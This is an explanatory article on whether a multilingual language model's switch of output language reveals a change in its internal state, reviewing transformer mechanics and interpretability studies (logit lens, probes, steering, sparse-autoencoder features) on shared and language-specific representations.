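# Does a switch of output language reveal a change of internal state in a multilingual language model?

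## What does the claim say, and what is an internal state?

A multilingual language model is a computer program that has learned from text in many languages and can continue a text in any of them. It usually answers in the language of the question, but a model working in English sometimes switches to Chinese without being asked. In a typical case, a user asks in English how many of the first hundred whole numbers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model writes in English that the smallest such number is 60, then in Chinese that the next multiple, 120, is too large, and then in English that the answer is one. A reader may conclude that the model entered a different state when it switched to Chinese. Whether that follows depends on what "state" means, and on what researchers find when they read or alter the numbers inside such a model.

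### How the view arose

The view spread in January 2025 with o1, a model that OpenAI built to write reasoning text before it answers. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's newest AI model is switching languages to Chinese and others*, described users who saw o1 begin in English, shift to Chinese, Persian or another language, and deliver the final answer in English. The tasks ranged from simple counting to complex problems. One Reddit user wrote that the model "randomly started thinking in Chinese halfway through". Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*, which relayed a report by TechCrunch, put the verb in quotation marks. The marks are justified because the users saw Chinese text and inferred from it that the model was thinking in Chinese.

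Some observers went further and suggested that the switch serves a purpose. TechSpot reported one suggestion that o1 may choose whichever language is most efficient for the problem. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* included a commentator's version of this idea, that all languages share one internal space and the model reasons in whichever language fits best.

The idea is somewhat plausible because bilingual people do something similar. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes language switching in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained heavily on English and Chinese, as "human-like" and relates it to research on bilingual speakers who mix languages to reduce mental effort. A blogger at Towards AI noticed that DeepSeek switched to Chinese on particularly hard tasks. He is a native Arabic speaker who learned technical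 subjects in English and finds it hard to write about them in Arabic, and he recalled his teachers saying that a person with two languages has two brains.

Researchers use similar language. In *Budget Alignment*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe a model that takes a mathematics question in Japanese and replies in Japanese while "behind the scenes, it’s reasoning in English/Chinese". Their concern is practical: users cannot check reasoning text they cannot read. But the phrase could lead readers to assume that the model's computation is in the same language as that text.

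TechSpot also quotes Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, who takes the opposite view. He said the model does not know what language is or that languages differ: "It's all just text to it." Both views are claims about the inside of the model, so we first need some account of what is inside it.

### How a transformer writes a word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for looking inside them, describes a transformer's parts in a single notation. One example prompt, from *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), is the French *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'*, or "the boat was sailing smoothly on the".

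Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The token's row is a long list of numbers (a vector) that serves as the model's initial representation of that token.

Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. If x is the vector for one token on entering a layer, then:

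x (after attention) = x + attention(x)

x (leaving the layer) = x (after attention) + feed-forward(x after attention)

Zhang and colleagues simplify the sums by leaving out a rescaling step that real models apply. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers the model has computed for one token at one layer.

The attention block moves information between positions. For the token *l'*, it computes a weight for each token up to that point, with later tokens masked out, and copies in transformed versions of their vectors in proportion to the weights. One set of weight matrices determines how much each token contributes, and another determines what information is copied from it. The vector at *l'* can therefore encode both that the sentence is about a boat and that it is in French. The feed-forward block processes each position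 separately. Its units, called neurons, each respond to one pattern in the vector and add another.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a study of Meta's Llama-2 models, describes the vector's path through the layers as a gradual mapping from the embedding of the last prompt token to an output embedding, which determines the next-token probabilities. In the example, *eau* (water) should get a high probability, and the English *water* presumably gets a much lower one. The program then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

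Nothing in these steps refers to a language. The same weights process French and Chinese, the vocabulary includes both, and no switch puts the model into a Chinese mode. If a model distinguishes languages, it does so through patterns learned in training that show up in the activations.

The steps also limit where a changed state could be. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the text so far and the activations the model computes from it change. Once the program has drawn a Chinese token, that token is part of the input for every later step. The activations after a switch will therefore differ from those of a run that stayed in English, whatever caused the switch. A difference that researchers find after the first Chinese word may be a result of that word.

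### Three senses of "internal state"

In the narrowest sense, the internal state is the activations at a token. These differ between *the* and *boat*, and even between two occurrences of *the* in one sentence, because the preceding text is different. A switch from English to Chinese therefore changes the state, but so does moving from one English word to the next. In this sense, the claim is trivially true, since the change of state isn't specific to switching languages.

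A more useful sense is the represented language, meaning the information in the activations about which language is in use, expected or under discussion. These can be different languages. When a user asks in English for a reply in French, English is in use and French is expected, while an English essay on Chinese grammar has Chinese under discussion. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that switch language by mistake, identified small groups of neurons that help a model keep track of the intended language. According to the study, multilingual writing depends on two interacting processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents meaning. Guzdial's remark is thus right about the architecture, which treats all tokens alike, but too strong as a description of a trained model. A trained model may carry a signal that distinguishes one language from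 another even if it has no concept of language in any richer sense.

Such a signal is often hard to find in single neurons. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more things than they have neurons by giving each thing its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a much longer list. An item that responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text, is called a feature.

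The word "state" can also mean a disposition, a tendency that holds across many prompts, such as a belief, a value or a way of solving problems. The saying about two brains is a claim of this kind. In *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a standard personality questionnaire in several languages. The scores varied weakly but significantly with the language, and the researchers attribute part of the variation to the language switch itself rather than to the translation of the questions. They also compared five English-speaking countries and found distinct traits for each, which they attributed to stereotypes. So the scores can change while the language stays the same, and a score that changes with the language need not mean that the model has a separate character for each language. Because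 a disposition has to hold across many answers, two Chinese sentences in the middle of a sum cannot establish one.

Much of the popular view's appeal comes from confusing these senses of "internal state". When the output language switches, the activations certainly change, and the represented language may well change too. But readers usually conclude that the model's dispositions or way of thinking have changed, which doesn't follow from either of those changes.

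### The three claims

The idea that a switch of output language reveals a change of internal state involves three claims. They need different evidence, and one may be true while the others are false.

(a) Changing the prompt language changes the representations of the content.

(b) A switch in the output reveals a change that occurred at the switch.

(c) The output language shows what language the model reasons in.

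Claim (a) concerns the input. An English question and its Chinese translation have different tokens, so some activations must differ. It is an open question whether the model represents the content, such as "divisible by 3, 4 and 5", with the same pattern in every language (a shared representation) or with a different pattern in each (a language-specific one). If the representation is shared, the model can also represent that the question is in Chinese and still process the problem in the same way.

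Claim (b) is true only if something in the activations, beyond the choice of the next word, changed just before the first Chinese token. The change could instead have come much earlier, or only afterwards as a result of the Chinese text. There may also have been no change, since sampling can pick an unlikely token.

In early 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, complained on its forum that the agent had switched to Chinese (*Composer suddenly switching to Chinese*). The user pasted the agent's own account of the lapse, which included "corrective actions" and a rule to match the user's language in future. Cursor replied that this was a known issue with chat context, in which the agent "gets confused and may switch to a different language or topic". If this diagnosis is right, the fault was in the text the model was receiving before any Chinese appeared, and the same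 fault could change the topic without changing the language. The agent's account is no evidence either way, because the model produced it in the same way as the Chinese.

Claim (c) is what people usually mean by "thinking in Chinese". If "thinking" means the reasoning text, the claim is true by definition whenever that text is in Chinese. The more interesting claim is about the computation that produces the answer, which can happen before the text is complete. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested for this by cutting off the reasoning text at successive points and making the model answer from what it had written so far. A correct answer at an early cut suggests that the model had already worked it out in its hidden states.

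Models did this less on harder tasks. Some of the early answers seem to have come from memory, but the effect remained evident for languages with plentiful training text, and it grew with model size. The study also reports that the internal dynamics were shared across languages. This is evidence against inferring the language of the computation from the language of the written text, at least for easier problems. The written steps probably matter more on hard problems, where the early answers were weaker and where observers most often report a switch.

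### Reading and intervening

Evidence about all three claims comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers use a probe, a method that reads a property, such as language, from activations without altering them. In the second, they carry out an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run, and observe the effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish localizing, which they liken to diagnosis, from steering, although they count some causal tests as diagnosis.

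A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Suppose that one direction v in the residual stream carries the language of the text, so that an activation has the form

x = r + c·v

where c is high for Chinese and low for English, and r is everything else. A probe that measures c will name the language correctly every time. But each later part of the model receives x only after multiplying it by a weight matrix W, which gives rW + c·vW. If vW is zero for every later matrix, the unembedding included, then c has no effect on anything the model goes on to write (leaving aside the rescaling step, as before). Real networks are rarely so tidy. Still, a Chinese token reveals its language in its embedding alone, so a successful language probe on Chinese text is no surprise and says little about how the model solves a problem.

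The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. It can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it will often return a word in some language even if the activation represents something that belongs to no particular language. The "latent language" that researchers describe is therefore the language that a measuring method assigns to the intermediate activations.

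An intervention tests whether information in a model's activations affects its output. Researchers can add a vector to the residual stream (steering) or copy in activations from another run (patching). If the output changes as predicted, what they altered can affect it. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* used a logit lens to read the layers, then steered the models, and found that steering vectors computed in English worked better than vectors computed in the language of the prompt and answer. The steering result is stronger evidence than the lens reading because it shows that a direction derived from English can affect text in another language. It does not quite show that the model relies on that direction without intervention. A strong intervention can move activations to values they never reach in an ordinary run, and a failed one may only mean that the model also carries the same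 information elsewhere.

A direct test of claim (b) in the counting example would be to take the activation at the last English token before the Chinese, replace the part that represents the expected language with its value from a run that stayed in English, and check whether the model still switched to Chinese. Users of o1 could not do this because they saw only text. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI made the same point at the time, telling reporters that nobody can back up such observations on a deployed system, according to Gizmodo. Most of the research therefore uses models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama.

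## What changes inside when the same question is put in another language?

Changing the prompt language partly changes how the model represents the content. When researchers give a model the same sentence in two languages, a good share of the features active in the middle layers are the same for both. The activations also carry a separate signal for the language of the text. Fewer features are shared in the first and last layers, in smaller models, and for languages and scripts that are rare in the training text.

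### Shared content plus a language offset

A simple way to picture this is to treat an activation as a sum:

x = content + language offset

The content part depends on what the sentence means and the offset depends only on its language. Suppose that activations have just three numbers and that a certain question has the content (3, 1, 0). English adds the offset (0, 0, 2) and Chinese adds (0, 0, −2), which gives:

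English: (3, 1, 2)

Chinese: (3, 1, −2)

Researchers often compare two activations by their cosine, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. We compute it by multiplying the vectors entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two lengths. The sum here is 9 + 1 − 4 = 6 and each length is √14, so the cosine is 6/14, or about 0.43. If we subtract the offsets, both vectors become (3, 1, 0) and the cosine is 1, so the lower value comes from the offsets and not from a difference in how the model represents the question in Chinese. A probe that reads only the third number of the original vectors can still tell the two languages apart perfectly.

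The raw cosine can also rank sentences misleadingly. A second English question with different content, (1, 3, 0), would have the activation (1, 3, 2). Its cosine with the first English question is 10/14, or about 0.71, which is higher than the first question's cosine with its own Chinese translation. So neither a low cosine nor a perfect language probe shows that the model represents the content differently in the two languages.

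In a real model nobody knows the offset in advance, so researchers estimate it by averaging the activations over a large amount of text in each language, hoping that the content averages out. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, did this for 88 languages in XLM-R, an older model that fills in masked words instead of continuing a text. They described each language by its average activation and the directions in which its activations vary most. Describing the median language this way took 335 of the model's 768 dimensions.

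The researchers then forced the activations for one language to fit the directions in which another language's activations vary. When they also substituted the other language's average, the model's predictions became much worse. When they kept the original average, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with the language's own directions. The activations for different languages therefore seem to vary in much the same directions around different averages. By a separate geometric measure, the Spanish and Chinese directions in layer eight differed about as much as a language's directions differ from the same directions rotated by two degrees.

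Chang and colleagues also tested whether the offset affects the output by adding the difference between two languages' averages to activations from the first language. In the toy example, this means adding (0, 0, −4) to the English activation, which gives exactly the Chinese one. In XLM-R, this shift, combined with a projection onto the target language's directions, raised the share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the share in the original language's vocabulary from 75% to 21%. The offset therefore affects which words the model predicts. However, the researchers did not check whether the predicted words were the right ones, so the result doesn't show that the meaning survived the shift.

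Parts of speech provide better evidence for a shared part. XLM-R receives no information about which words are nouns or verbs, but Chang and colleagues found directions along which nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate clusters regardless of language. This does not show that meaning is shared too. Chang and colleagues also studied only one model, small by current standards, and 52 of their 88 languages are Indo-European, which they say may make languages look more alike than they are. The averages also don't isolate language perfectly, because web text in different languages covers different topics and some of that difference ends up in the estimated offset.

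### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) gives the most detailed account of content shared across languages in a large model. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the model completed the prompt with a word for "large" in the language of the prompt. The researchers broke the computation into features and traced which features influenced which others.

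"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when a model is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the computation has three parts: the operation (find the opposite), the operand (small) and the language. On the word "small", *petit* or 小, features in the early layers represent smallness in size. At the end of the prompt, features in the middle layers represent the request for an opposite. Together these activate features for "large". Other features track the language, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. They activate output features specific to that language, which turn "large" into a word in that language.

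The features for the operation and for "large" are mostly the same in all three languages. Of the 27 features in the groups that Anthropic identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. So how much each feature contributes to the answer depends on the language.

The researchers then changed the operation, the operand and the language separately. To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. To change the operand, they replaced the smallness features with heat features from an English prompt about "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Finally, they replaced the early features that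 detect the prompt's language with those for another language. The answer changed language, but the operation and the operand stayed the same.

The first two swaps are strong evidence against a separate Chinese way of solving the problem, because features taken from English text did the same job in the Chinese prompt. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in an ordinary synonym prompt before they changed the answer, and the researchers set them to six times the ordinary level. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which is reassuring, but the features are never that active in an ordinary run. The method also could not trace attention, which carries one important step, from "opposite" to "large". And finding the opposite of a common adjective is much easier than the problems on which users have seen models switch language.

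To see whether the sharing extends beyond such prompts, Anthropic collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the layers' roles, since the first layers process the tokens of a particular language and the last ones choose them. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the two pairs that do not share an alphabet.

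This pattern does not seem to be unique to Claude. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a series of models trained on different mixtures of languages also used nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in the later layers. Neither result settles whether the shared representations are neutral between languages. Anthropic found, for example, that the shared features for "large" often connect more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

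### Grammar that several languages share

The work on Claude covers three languages with very large amounts of training text. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in 23 languages in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. Grammar differs between languages in ways that translating a single adjective doesn't reveal. They compared two open models of the same size: Meta's Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built to support all 23 languages.

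For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, researchers trained a probe to detect the concept from activations at layer 16, in the middle of the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated which of its features most influenced each probe. They then compared the 32 most influential features for the same concept across languages. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

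Next, the researchers removed from the activations every feature that ranked highly in at least two languages. This reduced the probes' average performance on Llama 3 to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Two languages is a low bar for calling a feature multilingual, but removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features still reduced performance to 64%. A fairly small set of widely shared features therefore accounts for most of what the probes detect.

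This does not yet show that the model uses those features, since a probe can rely on information that the model ignores. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed a single feature at an artificial value. This often changed the grammar of the translation, for instance from present to past tense or from masculine to feminine, and rarely changed the other concepts they tested. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. They also had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and setting it too high could make the model repeat one token indefinitely. Some features with a large effect on the probes had much less effect on what the model wrote.

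Perhaps the most informative result is that the amount of overlap was largely the same in Llama and Aya, so a model doesn't need a balanced mixture of languages to develop shared grammatical features. Brinkmann and colleagues think a model trained mostly on English is still likely to represent grammar in a way that suits English best.

### Questions that mix two languages

Bilingual people often mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied where a model places prompts that mix two languages. They took 955 factual questions in English and paired English with nine other languages, including Korean, Hindi, French and Toba Batak. Each question had four versions: all English, all in the other language, an English sentence with foreign words, and a foreign sentence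 with English words. For example, "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" is an English sentence with the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*.

At each layer they averaged the activations over the tokens of the question. They then took the mixed question's cosine with its English version and subtracted its cosine with the foreign version. They call this difference the Anchor Bias, and it is positive when the mixed question lies nearer to the English one. If a mixed question in the toy example had the activation (3, 1, 1), its cosine would be about 0.97 with the English version and 0.64 with the Chinese one, so its Anchor Bias would be about 0.32. All three versions would have the same content, so a positive or negative value reflects the language of the representation and not, by itself, its meaning.

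Real activations need one correction, because even unrelated questions can have a high cosine. If m is the average cosine between random questions at a given layer, Park and colleagues replace each cosine s with

(s − m) / (1 − m)

so that a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.5 when the average is 0.8.

Over the upper half of the layers in ten models, Anchor Bias averaged +0.246 for English sentences with foreign words and −0.320 for foreign sentences with English words. The difference was small in the early layers and largest in the last 30%. It remained when Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese replaced English as the first language of the pair, so it isn't just a preference for English.

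Grammar alone does not explain the difference between the two kinds of mixed sentence, because they also contain different amounts of each language. About 59% of the tokens were English in the first kind and 40% in the second. Since the measure averages over tokens, some of the difference would arise even if grammar had no effect. The gap persisted among questions with roughly equal numbers of tokens from each language, which suggests that grammar does contribute. But when the researchers kept the same words and changed only their order, the language of the words determined which version the mixed question was nearer to, and the grammar affected only how much nearer. So a mixed prompt does not put the model into one language or the other, and its position depends on both the words and their order.

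The position also seems to affect the answers. Park and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. The average was 14.8 for questions in English, 11.3 for English sentences with foreign words, 8.7 for foreign sentences with English words, and 6.7 for questions wholly in the other language. We would not expect such large differences if all content were shared and the offset affected only the choice of output words. They also moved the activations of the foreign words towards the average for the English words in the same question, but only in the last 30% of layers. The average score rose in all 13 models tested, but only by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and the gain was not statistically significant in two of them.

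Moving the activations towards English might have helped only because it encouraged the model to answer in English, the language of the correct answers. But when one model was required to answer in Korean or Spanish instead, the intervention still helped by 0.4 to 0.5 points. This suggests that, at least on hard factual questions, the language of a question affects how well the model retrieves the answer as well as which words it uses. The gains are small, though, and leave most of the difference between languages unexplained.

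### Where models share less

Translating a prompt alters the activations, but so do milder changes, and it helps to compare them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) makes this comparison with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, using Google's open model Gemma-3-27B. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing a word.

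Karne measured overlap as Anthropic did, but counted only the features active at the last token of each sentence. The table gives averages over all layers.

| What differs between the two sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language, with the same alphabet (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
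| Alphabet, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including the meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

If two sentences activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 56% of them, compared with about 23% for the unrelated pair. The table also shows that rewording an English sentence in English changes a considerable part of the active features. Changing the language has a larger effect, but finding that some features changed isn't enough to distinguish it from an ordinary paraphrase.

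The overlap between English and Russian drops in the first layer or two, rises to 0.57 somewhat below the middle of the network, and then declines towards the output. This agrees with what Anthropic found in Claude. Chang and colleagues saw a related change in XLM-R, where activations grouped loosely by language family in the middle layers but more by alphabet in the early layers and the last one. Together with the late peak in Anchor Bias, these results suggest that researchers who look only at the final layers will see the largest differences between languages, and that many of these differences come from preparing the next word.

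Larger models tend to share more features across languages. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared five Gemma models on sentences written in Serbian's two alphabets, which the models split into entirely different tokens. The overlap in features between the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights), to 0.65 in the largest, with 27 billion, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. In the smallest model, a sentence's features overlapped only slightly more with its version in the other alphabet than with an unrelated sentence. The experiment used only 30 sets of sentences and one family of models, but it found the same trend as Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model.

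Few features seem to belong to a single language. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* tallies 16,384 features from Tiny Aya, a model for more than 70 languages, and classifies about 76% as universal, 6% as specific to a script and 1.4% as specific to a language. Most of the language-specific features respond to Irish or Welsh. The same post describes the model inventing facts in fluent Thai while its Thai features were active as usual. The test was too small to establish much, but it suggests that a feature that signals Thai may not indicate how well the model handles the content.

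### Feature labels outside English

Much of this evidence depends on knowing what a feature stands for. Models have too many features for people to inspect them all, so researchers usually have another language model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a short label, such as "political leaders". If most of those passages are in English, the label may describe what the feature does in English but be unreliable in other languages.

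Karne tested this on the same 300 sentences, using feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described the text's content rather than its form. A feature that tracks a topic should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian, so he counted how often it failed to. At layer 16 of Gemma's 62 layers, the features missed 14.8% of English paraphrases and 21.0% of Serbian versions. At layer 53, they missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and 30.1% of the Serbian versions, about four times as many.

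Serbian shows the problem more clearly because the same sentences can be written in two alphabets. At layer 16 the features did about equally well on both, but at layer 53 they missed 25.6% of sentences in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that the features miss more sentences in forms that are rarer in training text. The ranking of the failure rates fits this explanation, but he did not test it directly.

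The comparison with English probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Karne chose features that had responded to the English and Russian sentences. This gives those two languages an advantage, so he describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, because he used neither of them to choose the features.

An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the model has lost the content. As Karne points out, a related but more general feature, perhaps one for athletes, may activate instead. If so, the model would represent the same topic less specifically in Cyrillic Serbian than in English. This caveat matters less for the experiments on Claude and Llama, where the researchers checked that the features were active in several languages and altered them to see the effect. It matters more when someone finds a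 labelled feature inactive on a Serbian prompt and concludes that the model is not representing the topic at all.

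## Does the model work in English between input and output?

A model that learned mostly from English text does work in English to some extent. When such a model translates a French word into Chinese, researchers can often read the English word from its middle layers. How much English they find depends on the model's training text and on the probe they use. Different probes often assign the same activations to different languages, so finding English is weak evidence that the model translates everything into English and back.

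### From *fleur* to 花

The logit lens treats the activation h after any layer as if it had come from the last one, which is possible because activations have the same length at every layer. Researchers multiply h by the unembedding matrix W_U and turn the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U h)

The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

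*Do Llamas Work in English?* applied the lens to Llama-2 to look for a hidden intermediate language. In one prompt, the researchers listed four French words with their Chinese translations, added *fleur* (flower), and let the model translate it. At the last layer, the most probable token was 花, the correct answer. In the intermediate layers it was the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

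A token such as "an" could be English, French or German, so the researchers looked for words whose language is unambiguous. For Chinese, they found 139 words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. This let them compare the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English translation at each layer. The model had to translate a word, repeat a word, or fill in the missing word in a short definition, such as one for "ball". They ran these tasks in Chinese, German, French and Russian on versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese.

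The translation and gap-filling tasks gave the same pattern at all three sizes. In the 80-layer version, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary for the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese word, which overtook it in the last ten layers. A first check on Mistral-7B, a model from another company, gave the same result.

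Repeating a Chinese word was an exception, because Chinese rose alongside English. The researchers suspect that the vocabulary is the cause. All of their Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The model seems to go through English less when a language has a single token for the concept. Some of the English read out between input and output may therefore reflect which words the vocabulary contains.

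### Concepts that lie closer to English words

The lens results seem to support a news article, mentioned in the study, that described a machine thinking in English and translating the conversation into Estonian at the last moment, but the researchers read them differently. They measured how much of each activation lies in directions that affect token scores. In the largest model, this quantity stayed at about 20% of the value for a typical token until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese took over. So during the English phase, most of the activation had little effect on the next word and could hold other information, such as the context or the language of the answer.

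They conclude that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, English is a pivot only at the level of meaning, and the model does not first produce an English word and then translate it.

A small example shows how the lens can return English without such a step. Suppose that activations have three numbers. The first represents the concept of a flower, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third holds information that does not affect the scores. Let the unembedding matrix have these two rows:

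flower: (3, 1, 0)

花: (2, −1, 0)

The English word has the larger first number because the model learned a stronger link between that word and the concept. A middle-layer activation of (2, 0, 5) then gives "flower" a score of 6 and 花 a score of 4. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "flower" a probability of 88%. The activation's second number is 0, so nothing in it marks it as English. If later layers change the activation to (2, −2, 0), the concept stays the same but the scores become 4 and 6, so the reading switches from English to Chinese and 花 has the 88% probability.

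The example shows only that this account is possible. The lens cannot confirm it, because it cannot detect directions that leave the scores unchanged. The tasks were also very simple, each with one obvious word as the answer.

### Nouns and verbs in running text

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* studied whole sentences instead of single words and came to a stronger conclusion. It had four models write 720 sentences each in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each output word, GPT-4o checked whether an exact English translation or a close synonym appeared among the words the logit lens decoded from the intermediate layers. In the French sentence about the boat, English equivalents appeared for *eau* (water), *lac* (lake) and *soleil* (sun), but not for *du* or *le*.

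This was the general pattern. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and articles rarely did, at least in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. For Mandarin, the share of all words that appeared in English first was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because no Mandarin word is spelled like its English translation, whereas "water" is the same word in Dutch and English. Aya had the most multilingual training of the four, which probably explains its low figure. Training languages do not explain why Mixtral used English more than Llama for French and German, which both models had learned well. The researchers suggest that model size may also matter.

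The difference between kinds of words fits poorly with the idea of an internal English draft, since a draft would contain articles and prepositions too. The test measures only whether the English word appears among the decoded words, so even the 71% figure does not show that English dominated the middle layers for all of those words.

The same researchers steered the models with a topic vector, made by subtracting the activations for one set of sentences from those for another, such as sentences about hate from sentences about love. They added it to the residual stream together with a second vector for the output language. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and did not break down into stuttering. Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best. The researchers argue that vectors from every language should work about equally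 well if the models represented concepts independently of language.

That argument is reasonable, but the English vector could also just be a better estimate of a direction that all the languages share. A model trained mostly on English may represent a topic more consistently in English sentences, so that averaging over a few of them gives a cleaner vector. English words also split into fewer tokens. In Llama, the test words averaged 1.4 tokens in English, 1.8 in Mandarin and 2.1 in German. The vectors had a cosine of about 0.8 between languages, which is compatible with a large shared part and a smaller part specific to each language.

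In another experiment, the researchers asked the same question about a capital city in two languages and blended the activations. Accuracy generally stayed between the models' scores in the two languages, and the blend mainly changed the language of the answer. All four models answered most often in English. They seem to store such facts in a form that several languages share, and to favor English when expressing them.

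### Models trained on other mixtures

If the English readings come from English training text, a model trained on different text should give different readings. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, which was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Many Japanese words need several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the lens probabilities of a word's successive tokens to get a probability for the whole word.

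| Model | Training text | Latent language when the answer is Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Mainly Japanese |

The latent language also changed with the language of the answer. When LLM-jp had to produce Chinese, the lens gave more probability to Japanese words than to English ones. When it had to produce French, the lens gave more to English words. Chinese shares many characters with Japanese, and French shares much of its vocabulary with English. Swallow did not follow this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues could not establish why.

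They also found a case where the English bias seemed to affect the content, not just the choice between two words for the same thing. They asked the models in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts in. The answer is April, which Japanese writes as "month four". In Llama-2's intermediate layers, the lens favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start, and "four" appeared only in the later layers. In Swallow, "nine" appeared in one layer, and in LLM-jp it did not appear at all. This is only one question, and the result may have a simpler explanation. Most of Llama-2's training text about schools was presumably about places where the year starts in September, and a model could learn that association without using English as a language of thought.

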